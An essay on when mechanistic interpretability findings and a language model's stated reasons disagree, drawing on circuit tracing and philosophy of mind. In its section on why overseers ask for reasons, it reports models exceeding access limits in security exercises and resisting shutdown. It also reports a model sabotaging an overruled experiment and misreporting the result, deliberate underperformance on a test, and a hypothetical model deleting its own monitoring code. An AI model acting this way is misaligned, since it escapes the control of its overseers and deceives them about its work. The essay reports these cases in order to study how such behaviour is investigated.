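# When mechanistic accounts and reason-level accounts of a model's decision disagree

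## Two ways to explain a model's decision

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. When a model answers a question, approves a payment or deletes a file, people can explain what it did in two ways. A mechanistic account explains the output by the network's internal states and computations. A reason-level account explains the output by what the model believed, wanted or considered a reason for it. Reason-level accounts are easy to get, because a model will usually give reasons when asked, while mechanistic accounts require special tools and a lot of work. The two sometimes disagree, and then an overseer (a person, team or institution that must judge a model's conduct and decide what to do about it) has to work out which to believe.

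### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known example is a simple addition problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked for a brief explanation of how it got there, the model said it had used the method children learn at school, adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 9.

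The researchers traced a different computation inside the network, which runs along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get roughly 92. Another handles only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Late in the network, these results combine to give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found the same components at work in the conversational setting as in the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", so the setting did not change the method.

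They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human-written explanations in its training text, which mention carrying. It learned to do arithmetic because training rewarded right answers, however the model computed them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, says this may be the reason. If this is correct, nothing in training forces the explanation to match the computation, and a match would be partly luck. Whether they match might also vary between models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that some language models add digit by digit, with largely independent circuits for each position, and that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry. "I carried the 1" could be a more accurate explanation for one of those models than for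 Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What researchers measure inside the network

Every mechanistic account starts from activations, the lists of numbers that represent the network's internal state at a given layer and token. Anyone with the model's weights can record activations, but interpreting them is harder because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

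Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that they have linked to a concept and labeled. A feature's strength measures how strongly its direction is present at a given token. Lindsey and colleagues obtained up to 30 million features by training a more legible substitute for part of the network, and they labeled each one by looking at the texts on which it became active. For arithmetic they could be more thorough, so they ran all ten thousand sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature responded. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active far from any plus sign, such as in a journal citation where the volume number is 36 and the year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the year of publication must end in 5. That breadth is some evidence that the label fits. Researchers still supply the label, however, and Pafla,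 Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that readers can mistake researchers' categories for the model's own concepts.

Features that feed one another form a circuit, a set of connected internal components that together carry out part of a computation. The last-digit path is one. Features for a final 6 and a final 9 feed the "6 plus 9" feature, which works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and that feature in turn feeds "the sum ends in 5". The table entry looks like a detour, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind the study, show why the network needs it. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, and at this stage the total is just a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Write h(a, b) for the total. Then

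h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4),

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both push the feature past its threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must do so too, and neither of those makes 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the two numbers. Something has to come in between.

An attribution graph is a diagram of such circuits that estimates which features influenced which others as the model produced one output for one prompt. Each arrow's value is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, and the values of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about a fifth. The pruned graph describes the legible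 substitute, which may work differently from the original network. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis, and they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When Anthropic released software for drawing these graphs on models with public weights, its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) described the graphs as "partially" revealing a model's steps.

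Researchers test the hypothesis by steering, which means changing activations during a run of the original model and measuring how the output changes. In the sum, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a final 6. This broke the last-digit path but left the size path almost unchanged, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. However, reversing the features for a final 9 produced 91, where the same logic (6 + 6) predicts 92, and the researchers caution against reading too much into the exact digits. It is safer to infer that the model uses these features to determine the last digit and determines the rough size elsewhere. Steering is one form of counterfactual test, which means changing one thing in the input or the internal state and measuring whether the behavior changes.

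Unlike the addition study, much other work depends on probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To find out whether the activation at the equals sign contains the last digit of the sum, researchers would record that activation for many sums, label each record with the right digit, train the classifier on some of the records and test it on the rest. The probe's accuracy measures how easily the property can be recovered, not whether the model uses it, so a probe result is more informative when a steering experiment accompanies it. Lindsey and colleagues write that probes suit a researcher who already has a hypothesis, and that finding the hypothesis is often the harder part. Activation verbalizers, newer tools that use a language model to describe another model's activations in words, depend less on having a hypothesis in advance, but their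 descriptions can include invented details.

### Where reason-level accounts come from

A model often writes a chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer, which an overseer can read in the transcript. In the sum there was none, because the request for a one-word answer left no room for it. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this implicit reasoning, where all the steps take place in activations. Explicit reasoning puts steps into words. Each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can take more steps by writing them out than its fixed number of layers allows. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier tokens) that look back at "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". A chain of thought can therefore be among the causes of an answer, but it is not necessarily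 a complete or accurate list of them.

An overseer can also ask the model about its decision afterwards, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the sum. For a long task, this takes more steps. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. Its investigators cut a transcript off, inserted a question from a human, and had the model continue from there, which they could do at any point and as often as they liked. A general question about what was going on often got a different answer from a pointed one about whether the model was connected to the real internet. The model also writes such answers in response to the question, not while deciding what to do, so they cannot have influenced an action already taken.

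A stated reason is one the model itself gives, either in its chain of thought or when someone asks later. An inferred reason needs no statement from the model. An observer varies the situation, records how the behavior changes, and attributes to the model the reason that best fits the pattern. This would work even for the sum. If a model added column by column and sometimes forgot the carry, its wrong answers would be exactly ten too low and would occur only on sums that need a carry. If it joined a rough estimate to a last digit, its wrong answers would be ten too high or ten too low, whether or not the sum needed a carry. Enough wrong answers would favor one explanation over the other without anyone examining the network or asking the model for its reasons.

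With agents, the observer usually edits a transcript, reruns the model from that point and counts how often the action recurs. These experiments need not reveal a motive in the full human sense. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating the causes of bad behavior in AI models, defines motivations as simple factors that help explain behavior across many contexts. It adopts this definition partly because a model may have no single coherent point of view. For example, one circuit could drive an action while another represents a negative judgment of it. Gerson and Aditya, in their work on designing such experiments, point out a continuing difficulty, which is that many motivations can plausibly lead to the same action.

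### Why an overseer asks for reasons

An overseer has little need of a reason for a model's answer to 36 + 59, since anyone can check that 95 is right. When a model behaves harmfully, the overseer needs a reason to help predict what the model will do in new situations and choose a remedy that will still work there.

In an example from the same essay, a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors the model's actions. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures. The deletion looks the same in both cases. The essay calls a bad action a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the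 system knowingly violated the user's intent.

A misread instruction calls for an even simpler fix. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that models working through a set task sometimes resisted being shut down, which looks like a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined the behavior in the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model mistakenly treated finishing the task as its main goal. In this setting, rewriting the prompt to state plainly that allowing shutdown came first was enough to eliminate the resistance.

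In a simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a research agent, objected to a training experiment and was overruled by the project lead. The model then replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a successful run. It admitted the change only when questioned directly. Clearer instructions would have done little to help, because the model already understood the ones it had. Lynch and colleagues conclude that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes the harm and acts anyway. To tell the two apart, they consider what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behavior changed in similar runs.

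Innocent explanations are common enough that an overseer cannot skip this work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten worrying behaviors for which researchers later found more benign causes. In one, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test after reading a document about what would happen if it scored too well. It had often taken the document as an instruction to underperform. The ten cases were picked to make a point, so they are weak evidence of how common innocent causes are. They do show that a bad action alone reveals very little about a model's intent, and *Model Incrimination* (2026), a study of methods for finding malign intent, starts from the same premise.

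Errors in the other direction happen too. Anthropic's first report on its security incidents described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written in their chains of thought that the internet around them was a simulation. Under that explanation, the main remedy is to seal off the test environment properly. After a longer investigation, which included rerunning edited transcripts and examining activations, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it classed both as misalignment. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic still needed to seal the environment, but it also needed to address the models' training.

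An overseer in that position has two explanations of the same decision, a mechanistic account M and a reason-level account R. The overseer needs to know when both can be true and, if they can't, which should guide action. For 36 + 59, M describes the parallel paths and R describes carrying the 1. Whether they contradict each other depends on whether R is meant to report the steps the network took or only to show why 95 is the right answer.

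## Difference of level and real contradiction

Cognitive scientists faced this question long before language models existed, because people can correctly describe a computer or a brain in several ways. The vision scientist David Marr, the artificial intelligence pioneer Allen Newell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett each proposed a scheme for sorting such descriptions, and all three schemes still shape the discussion.

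### Three levels in a cash register

In *Vision* (1982), Marr explains his levels with a supermarket cash register. The highest level, which he calls the computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds prices because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods should make no difference. Paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Addition meets these conditions however the register represents its numbers.

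The middle level is representation and algorithm. An engineer has to choose a notation for the numbers and a procedure for adding the prices. With decimal numerals, the procedure could be to add the rightmost digits first and carry when their sum exceeds 9. According to Marr, most cash registers work this way. Several procedures will often do the same job in the same notation. The lowest level is the hardware. A child adding on paper and the transistors in a register can follow the same algorithm.

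A choice at one level leaves many options open at the others, so some facts need explaining at only one or two levels. For example, the afterimage of a bright bulb comes mainly from the physical workings of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. A brain network with two stable states presumably produces the flipping, but Marr thinks few people would accept an explanation that left out the drawing's two equally plausible three-dimensional readings.

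Evidence can also overturn a claim at one level without undermining the claim at the level above. In 1976 Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes to judge depth. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they published a different one. Their theory of what the brain was computing stayed the same. Similarly, a circuit study might show that a language model did not follow the procedure it described, but cast no doubt on what the model was computing.

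An earlier working paper, Marr (1976), *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels. It separated an abstract algorithm from the particular mechanisms that carry it out, and put the hardware below both. Most mechanistic accounts of language models belong at the extra level, that of particular mechanisms. A circuit made of features is more specific than a procedure, since different features could carry out the same procedure, but it isn't hardware, since the same chips can run different networks.

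### Knowledge, goals and stances

Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, began with the levels that computer engineers already used. These run from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to programs, which he called the symbol level. Above them he proposed the knowledge level, where a system has knowledge, goals and a set of actions, and obeys a single law, the principle of rationality. If the system knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People use this law all the time without needing a theory of the brain. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has promised to come, they expect her to arrive.

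Newell holds that engineers can define each level both on its own terms and in terms of the level below, and that the two definitions must agree. The knowledge level is unusual because no part of the machine can be identified as the knowledge, and no finite store could list all of it. A good chess program could act on endlessly many truths about a position, such as whether the queen can take a pawn, or whether it still could if the bishop moved. The program works out the ones it needs, so its knowledge depends on both its stored data and its processing.

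The knowledge level is also "radically incomplete", because a system's knowledge and goals often don't determine what it will do. Newell illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady or the Tiger?", in which a princess knows that one door hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival, and signals to her lover which door to open. A reader could know everything she knows and wants and still be unable to say which door she chose. Any explanation of her choice would have to come from a lower level.

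Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three stances that a person playing against a chess computer could take to predict its moves. From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of nature to trace the effects of electrical energy through the machine. This would work in principle but take impossibly long, so people mostly use it for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer won't reply. From the design stance, the player would follow the program and assume that each part does its job, so the prediction fails if a part malfunctions. From the intentional stance, the player would assume that the computer has information about the board, wants to win and will make the most reasonable move. This prediction fails wherever the design falls short of reasonable play.

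Dennett thought that only the intentional stance gave a player much hope of beating the best chess computers of the time. He also saw no inconsistency in the same person taking the intentional stance as an opponent, then switching to the design stance to improve the program or the physical stance to repair the machine.

| Scheme | Highest level | Middle level | Lowest level | When the highest-level description is right |
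|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marr | Computational theory | Representation and algorithm | Hardware | The machine computes that function, and the task calls for it |
| Newell | Knowledge level | Symbol level | Logic, circuits and devices | The program makes the system act, at least roughly, as that knowledge and those goals imply |
| Dennett | Intentional stance | Design stance | Physical stance | Ascribing those beliefs and goals predicts the behavior |

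The rows match only loosely. Marr's highest level can describe a cash register without attributing beliefs or goals to it. Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but Newell held that levels exist in the machine, while Dennett treated them as strategies of the observer. If Dennett is right, a reason-level account only has to predict well. Under Newell's scheme it also has to agree with the program underneath, so a finding about the program could show that the account is wrong.

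A model's stated reasons can belong to different levels even when they sound similar. "I answered 95 because 36 and 59 make 95" describes the function the model computed, while "I carried the 1" describes an algorithm for computing it.

### The chess program and its queen

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalls hearing the designer of one chess program criticize a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. None of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early", and the tendency emerged from computations about other things.

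Dennett was arguing against *The Language of Thought* (1975), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to an inner sentence with that content. If Fodor was right, the designer's remark was at best a loose way of speaking, because the program had no such sentence. Dennett thought the remark correctly ascribed a belief to the program, and that most beliefs also lack a matching inner sentence. For example, people believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though hardly anyone has ever had that thought.

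Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, described how such a program might work. The first possibility, which he finds boring, is that the code contains a rule to bring out the highest-rated piece whenever certain conditions hold, and those conditions usually arise early, when that piece is the queen. The code would contain no reference to early queen moves, but the running program would construct the goal of deploying the queen. Someone who inspected only the code would miss that goal. The equivalent mistake with a language model would be to examine the weights and ignore the activations.

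In other designs the goal never appears, even while the program is running. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to a more valuable one only if it finds no acceptable move, and its scoring rewards aggression, which suits the middle game. Few opening moves by lesser pieces are aggressive enough to score well, so the program reaches the queen too soon. Or the program might have weak tactics for controlling the center of the board. Good opponents would exploit them in similar ways, and the queen would have to come out to protect the knights. Cummins points out that in this case drawing the queen out is the opponent's goal.

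He also imagines a program with an explicit instruction to deploy the queen early, and denies that even this instruction would be a belief. The program carries it out but can't use it as a premise in reasoning or revise it in light of evidence. Similarly, a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it doesn't believe that it should. Cummins therefore sets a stricter standard for belief than Dennett does, and rejects the designer's wording even where the prediction comes true.

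The designer's remark can be true as a claim about how the program tends to play, whichever of them is right about the word "belief", even if no part of the program corresponds to it. Likewise, an overseer who searches a network for a feature corresponding to a reason and finds none has not refuted the reason. But the mechanism determines in which situations the tendency holds. Against a beginner who never attacks the center, the program with weak center tactics would probably leave its queen at home, while the program with the badly tuned scoring would still bring it out. The designer's remark fits both programs, so anyone who relies on it against a new kind of opponent is guessing about the mechanism.

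### Whether higher-level explanations stand on their own

The classic defense of higher-level explanation is Fodor (1974), *Special Sciences*. Its target is the view that every law of a higher-level science, such as economics or psychology, must reduce to a law of physics. Take a higher-level law saying that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. To reduce it, a scientist would need three further laws:

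S₁ ⇄ P₁,  S₂ ⇄ P₂,  P₁ → P₂.

P₁ and P₂ are kinds that physics recognizes. The two laws with double arrows, called bridge laws, match each higher-level kind to a physical one. Fodor accepts that every individual event in economics or psychology is a physical event, but he denies that the higher-level kinds match physical ones.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. It applies to monetary exchanges, which people make by handing over wampum, paying with dollar bills or signing checks. A physical description covering all of these would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or", and very probably no law of physics concerns that list. He expects the same of psychology. Different nervous systems may produce the same psychological result in different ways, and a machine could fit the laws of psychology without neurons.

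A reason-level account can cover cases that have different mechanisms, which is a strong argument for keeping such accounts. "The model refuses payments that it takes to be fraudulent" might hold for thousands of prompts and several models, even if the circuits differed from one case to the next. A circuit traced on one prompt could not replace that generalization, and a list of all the circuits would obscure what they had in common.

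Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, separates the reductionist claim that physics can explain each individual occurrence that a higher-level science can explain from the claim that physics can explain every higher-level law. He criticizes the multiple realizability argument, which supposedly refuted both claims, and finds that one of its premises supports a form of reductionism. An overseer is often concerned with an individual occurrence, such as one payment or one deleted file. Since Fodor agrees that each event falls under physical laws, his argument gives no reason to think that a mechanistic account of that one decision is impossible.

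Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, objects that Fodor wavers between an epistemological and a metaphysical sense of autonomy. Roughly, the epistemological sense is that economists can discover and use their laws without knowing the physics, and the metaphysical sense is that the truth of those laws does not depend on physics. Epistemological autonomy is enough to justify consulting a model's reasons before anyone has traced its circuits, but later findings about the circuits can still count against those reasons. On Fodor's own theory, a belief requires an inner sentence, so discovering that a network has no such sentence would be evidence that it lacks the belief.

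The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver took the opposing side in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011). They discussed functional explanations, which break a capacity down into simpler ones. A psychologist might explain remembering by saying that people encode, store and retrieve information. Piccinini and Craver regard such an explanation as a sketch of a mechanism with some details missing. Anyone who offers it is committed to the existence of components that encode, store and retrieve. If researchers find that the system works in some other way, the explanation is false.

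The best argument for their view is that rival explanations can fit the same outputs. Dennett gives the example of dividing 67 by 12. One person subtracts 12 repeatedly, counts five subtractions and has 7 left over. Another does long division. Both methods give the right answer for every pair of numbers, but there is still a fact about which one each person used, and Dennett adds that asking them is not always the best way to find out. If no finding about mechanism could count against a functional explanation, that explanation would describe only one way the answer might have come about.

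A defender of autonomy can answer that many good explanations don't break anything down into steps. Gresham's law and the remark about the queen, for example, have no missing steps for a physicist to supply. This seems right, but it applies only to explanations of that sort. To say that a person did long division is to make a claim about the steps they took, and a discovery about those steps can refute it.

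The sketch view need not treat lower levels as more real than higher ones, though defenders of autonomy may also suspect that it does. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that mechanisms contain other mechanisms, so no single level is the mechanistic one. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism involving ion channels. The same applies inside language models, where researchers find finer or coarser features depending on the settings they choose, and one feature may split into several. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network, and they would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Being at a lower level is therefore not enough reason to prefer a mechanistic account to a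 reason-level account when the two disagree.

### A test for contradiction

The two sides of this dispute disagree more about explanation in general than about particular cases. Behavior can settle whether a system has a certain tendency, and findings about its mechanism are evidence about whether it went through certain steps. To find out whether two accounts of the same decision conflict, an overseer should work out what each implies would happen if something were different.

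A mechanistic account M and a reason-level account R contradict each other when they predict different outputs for some change to the input or to the internal state. If there is no such change, they answer different questions, and both can be true. Write M(c) and R(c) for the outputs they predict after a change c. They contradict each other if

M(c) ≠ R(c)

for at least one c about which both make a prediction. Language models often respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next, so the prediction may be a frequency, such as deleting a file in 80% of runs.

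Both accounts already fit the model's actual output, so an overseer looking for a contradiction has to compare what they predict about cases that haven't happened yet. Reason-level accounts usually make predictions only about changes to the input. "The model refused because the request was dangerous" implies that the model would have agreed to a harmless version, but not what would happen if a researcher suppressed a particular feature, unless someone first spells out what the reason requires inside the network. Some reasons are so vague that they hardly predict anything. "I used my best judgment" is compatible with almost any mechanism, so it gives an overseer almost no information.

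A thought experiment by Dennett helps distinguish a difference of level from a real contradiction. Researchers have discovered all the psychological processes of a woman called Mary. They build a robot, Ruth, whose program models those processes, and another, Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but computes things differently. Dennett argues that if Mary believes something, then so do Ruth and Sally, because ascribing the belief predicts the actions of all three equally well. Sally's internal workings are no evidence against her having the belief, but they do contradict the claim that she reaches her conclusions the way Mary does. Her delays and errors might reveal this before anyone examined those workings.

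The definition has a practical weakness because nobody can try every change. Even a long series of matching predictions can't rule out a contradiction, though a single change can expose one. To find out which of two contradictory accounts is wrong, the overseer has to make the change and see what the model does, and the wrong account may be M.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Mechanistic and reason-level accounts can disagree in at least five ways, and one imaginary case can illustrate them all. A company uses a language model to check invoices. The model approves one, and when someone asks why, its answer is that the amount matched the purchase order. Researchers then trace what happened inside the network.

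Researchers might find that features for the two amounts fed a feature for "same number", which made approval more likely. M and R would then answer different questions. M explains how the model detected the match, and R explains what about the invoice counted in its favor. Both predict that the model would have rejected an invoice for a different amount, so they don't contradict each other.

The researchers might instead find that the explanation omitted a cause. The amounts did matter, but so did the supplier's familiar name, and without it the model would have rejected the invoice. If the company replaces the name with an unknown one, M predicts a rejection. R predicts an approval if the model meant R as the whole reason, and makes no prediction if R was only one reason among several. Every explanation leaves out some causes, and most of them, such as the invoice being legible, aren't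 worth mentioning. But a company worried about fraud would want to know about the name, because a fraudster could copy it.

If the decision depended only on the name and not on the amounts, R gives the wrong cause. If the amount on the invoice were $48,000 instead of $4,800, R would predict a rejection and M would predict an approval. Adding further reasons to R would not correct it, because the reason it already gives did not affect the decision.

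An invented procedure is harder to notice, because the result and even the main cause can be correct. Suppose the model says it added up the items on an invoice and compared the sum with the purchase order, but it compared only the printed total. The total matched, so the model approved the invoice. If a supplier removes an item from the invoice and leaves the total unchanged, R predicts the model will notice and M predicts it won't. A company that trusted the model's description would pay for goods that weren't on the invoice.

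In the last kind of contradiction, the two accounts attribute opposite attitudes to the model. The model's stated reason for approving the invoice is that it looked genuine, but researchers find a strong representation of forgery at the moment of approval. According to R, the model approved the invoice because it saw nothing wrong, while on this reading of M it had registered the forgery and approved the invoice anyway. To test this, the company could add a note pointing out the forgery and rerun the model. The note should usually prevent the approval if the model had missed the forgery, but make much less difference if the model had already taken it into account. The reading of M also needs checking, because a feature labeled "forgery" might be active only because the model had considered forgery and ruled it out.

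In the addition case, the reason-level account does not contradict the mechanistic account if it claims only that 95 is correct, because the two then concern different questions. If it claims to describe the model's procedure, it is false, because the model did not use the procedure it describes.

Some experiments on the network would not distinguish column addition from the parallel paths. Ameisen and colleagues steered the network to answer 98, but column addition would also give 98, the sum of 39 and 59. A better experiment would change only the last-digit features, to represent 1 and 2, and leave the size path working from 36 and 59. Column addition would then give 83, because 1 + 2 produces no carry, while the parallel paths would give 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3.

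## Whether a reason can be a cause alongside a circuit

Suppose the invoice-checking model has two good reasons to approve an invoice. The amount matches the purchase order, and the supplier has billed honestly for years. When asked why it approved the invoice, the model mentions only the amount. Either reason would justify the approval, so we can't tell which one the model acted on by judging how good the reasons are.

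### Having a reason and acting for it

The philosopher Donald Davidson discussed the human version of this problem in 1963, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He defines a primary reason as a favorable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. In his example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. The man's reason explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler, although the two are the same event. An overseer can face the same difficulty when a model deletes a log. "It wanted to free disk space" might explain why the model deleted a large file without explaining why it destroyed evidence.

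Many philosophers of the time, under the influence of Wittgenstein, denied that reasons could be causes. They thought a reason explains an action by redescribing it so it makes sense. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm, and we understand the movement once we learn that he is signaling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions, but he thought this left something out. The driver might know that he ought to signal and how to do it, but raise his arm at that moment to wave to a friend instead. He would have had a reason to raise his arm without raising it for that reason. Davidson proposed that the reason a person acts for is the one that causes the action.

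*Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning the earlier consensus and reports that many philosophers now regard the causal view as obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* lists several who still reject it, including Carl Ginet and Julia Tanney. Those who reject it need another way to explain the difference between the driver who signals and the driver who waves.

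If Davidson is right, a claim about a model's reason is partly a claim about what caused its output, so findings about the network can count against that claim. A consideration that had no effect on the approval was not the reason for it, even if it would have been a good justification. In a later essay on weakness of will, Davidson added that the reason with the strongest causal influence need not be the one the person considers best. A model could therefore rank its reasons honestly and correctly and still act on one it ranked low.

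Davidson also held that every mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect the two kinds of description. On this view, the model's registering that the amounts match could be the same event as a certain pattern of activations, just as flipping the switch was the same event as alerting the prowler. The reason and the circuit would then not be rival causes, although Jaegwon Kim thought they still would be.

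### The exclusion argument

Even if there is only one event, there is still a question about which of its properties made the difference. It could have led to the approval because it was a belief about the amounts, or only because it was a certain pattern of activations. Kim argued that the physical properties leave no causal role for the mental ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents his argument as a conflict among four individually plausible principles.

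1. Some events have mental causes. For example, the model approved the invoice because it believed that the amounts matched.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The input, the weights and any random numbers used to pick tokens are together enough to produce the approval.
3. Mental causes are distinct from physical ones. The main support for this is multiple realizability, since two models with different circuits could both believe that the amounts match.
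4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless it is overdetermined.

A house fire is overdetermined if lightning strikes just as someone drops a lit match in the garbage, because the two processes are independent and either would have burned the house down. The model's activations determine whether it has the belief, so the two aren't independent and the exception for overdetermination doesn't apply. By the second principle, the physical state is enough to produce the approval, and by the third, the belief is distinct from that state. The fourth then implies that the belief didn't cause the approval, which contradicts the first. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes a 1991 passage in which Kim considered it absurd to treat every such action as overdetermined.

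For each of the four claims, some philosophers have avoided the conclusion by rejecting it. The second would be hard to reject for a language model, since engineers can rerun the computation and find no step that needs another cause. The third is easier to reject. A reductionist would say that in each model the belief is whatever internal state plays the belief's role there, so there is only one cause with two names. Kim himself was a kind of reductionist.

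The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that the exclusion argument applies to economics, geology and biology as well as to beliefs. It also seems to apply to circuits. Chips of different designs can run the same network, so a feature is distinct from any particular pattern of voltages, just as a belief is distinct from any particular circuit, and the voltages are sufficient for the output. Anyone who uses the argument to dismiss the model's reason must therefore dismiss the attribution graph too, so an overseer can't use the argument to prefer a mechanistic account to a reason-level one.

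### Red, scarlet and what would have changed the outcome

Stephen Yablo's reply to Kim involves Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. She is shown a scarlet target and pecks. As *Proportionality* (2021) recounts, Yablo thinks the cause is the target's being red, rather than its being scarlet. Sophie would have pecked at crimson too, so the exact shade is irrelevant. Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect when it includes what the effect required and nothing more.

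Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two don't compete as causes the way lightning and a match do. Yablo thinks physical states are related to mental states in much the same way. If so, a pattern of activations could be one way of believing that the amounts match, and the belief could be the proportional cause of the approval.

Proportionality sometimes favors the more specific description. If the trainers had rewarded Sophie only for pecking at scarlet, "scarlet" would be the right answer and "red" would be too broad. Finding the right level of description for the invoice model requires an experiment. If the model approves matching invoices whether the amounts are in digits or in words, and the internal states differ but have the same effect, then "it believed that the amounts matched" is a good description of the cause. If it approves only when the same string of digits appears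 twice, the cause is narrower, and anyone who uses the belief to predict what the model will do will make bad predictions about invoices with the amount written in words.

A skeptic might also argue that a state's meaning is not part of the cause. That meaning depends partly on things outside the system, and an internal symbol with the same shape would have had the same effect whatever it meant. Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, calls this a threat "from within", in contrast to the threat "from below" that neural states pose. He concedes that his own principle seems to invite this argument, but answers that the skeptic misuses the principle in a way that would eliminate causal relations altogether.

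Under James Woodward's interventionist theory, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X. Storms follow falling barometer readings, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm, so the reading isn't a cause. Woodward applied this theory to the exclusion argument in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008) and returned to the subject in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011).

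To test whether the belief matters, the experimenter should hold fixed the supplier's name, which might affect the approval independently. Holding the activations fixed as well would make the experiment impossible, because the belief can't change unless the activations do. Woodward concludes that a property can be a cause even though it depends on a lower-level property and is not identical to it. According to *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, he maintains that Kim's argument can't be stated coherently in interventionist terms, because it assumes that causes produce their effects, whereas interventionism requires only that they make a difference.

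Critics have replied that Woodward's original definition of an intervention does require holding the activations fixed, in which case his theory would exclude mental causes too. Supporters have since proposed revised definitions. Woodward has also weakened his claim about proportionality. He now holds that it permits the more general description but doesn't require it, since a complete physical description might be as proportional to the effect as a mental one. He adds that complete physical descriptions are never available in practice. This point is weaker for language models, since a company can save every weight and activation. But an overseer can't tell from billions of numbers recorded in one run which other invoices the model would approve.

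None of this will persuade someone who thinks that only the voltages really cause anything, but an overseer doesn't need to persuade them. To choose a remedy, the overseer needs to know what would change the model's behavior, and the exclusion argument gives no reason to doubt that changing the model's beliefs would do that.

### Testing an algorithm inside a network

Atticus Geiger and colleagues have built on this interventionist idea with causal abstraction, a method for language models and other networks. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and checks whether changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Williams and colleagues see the method as a formal version of the view that high-level and low-level descriptions can serve different purposes.

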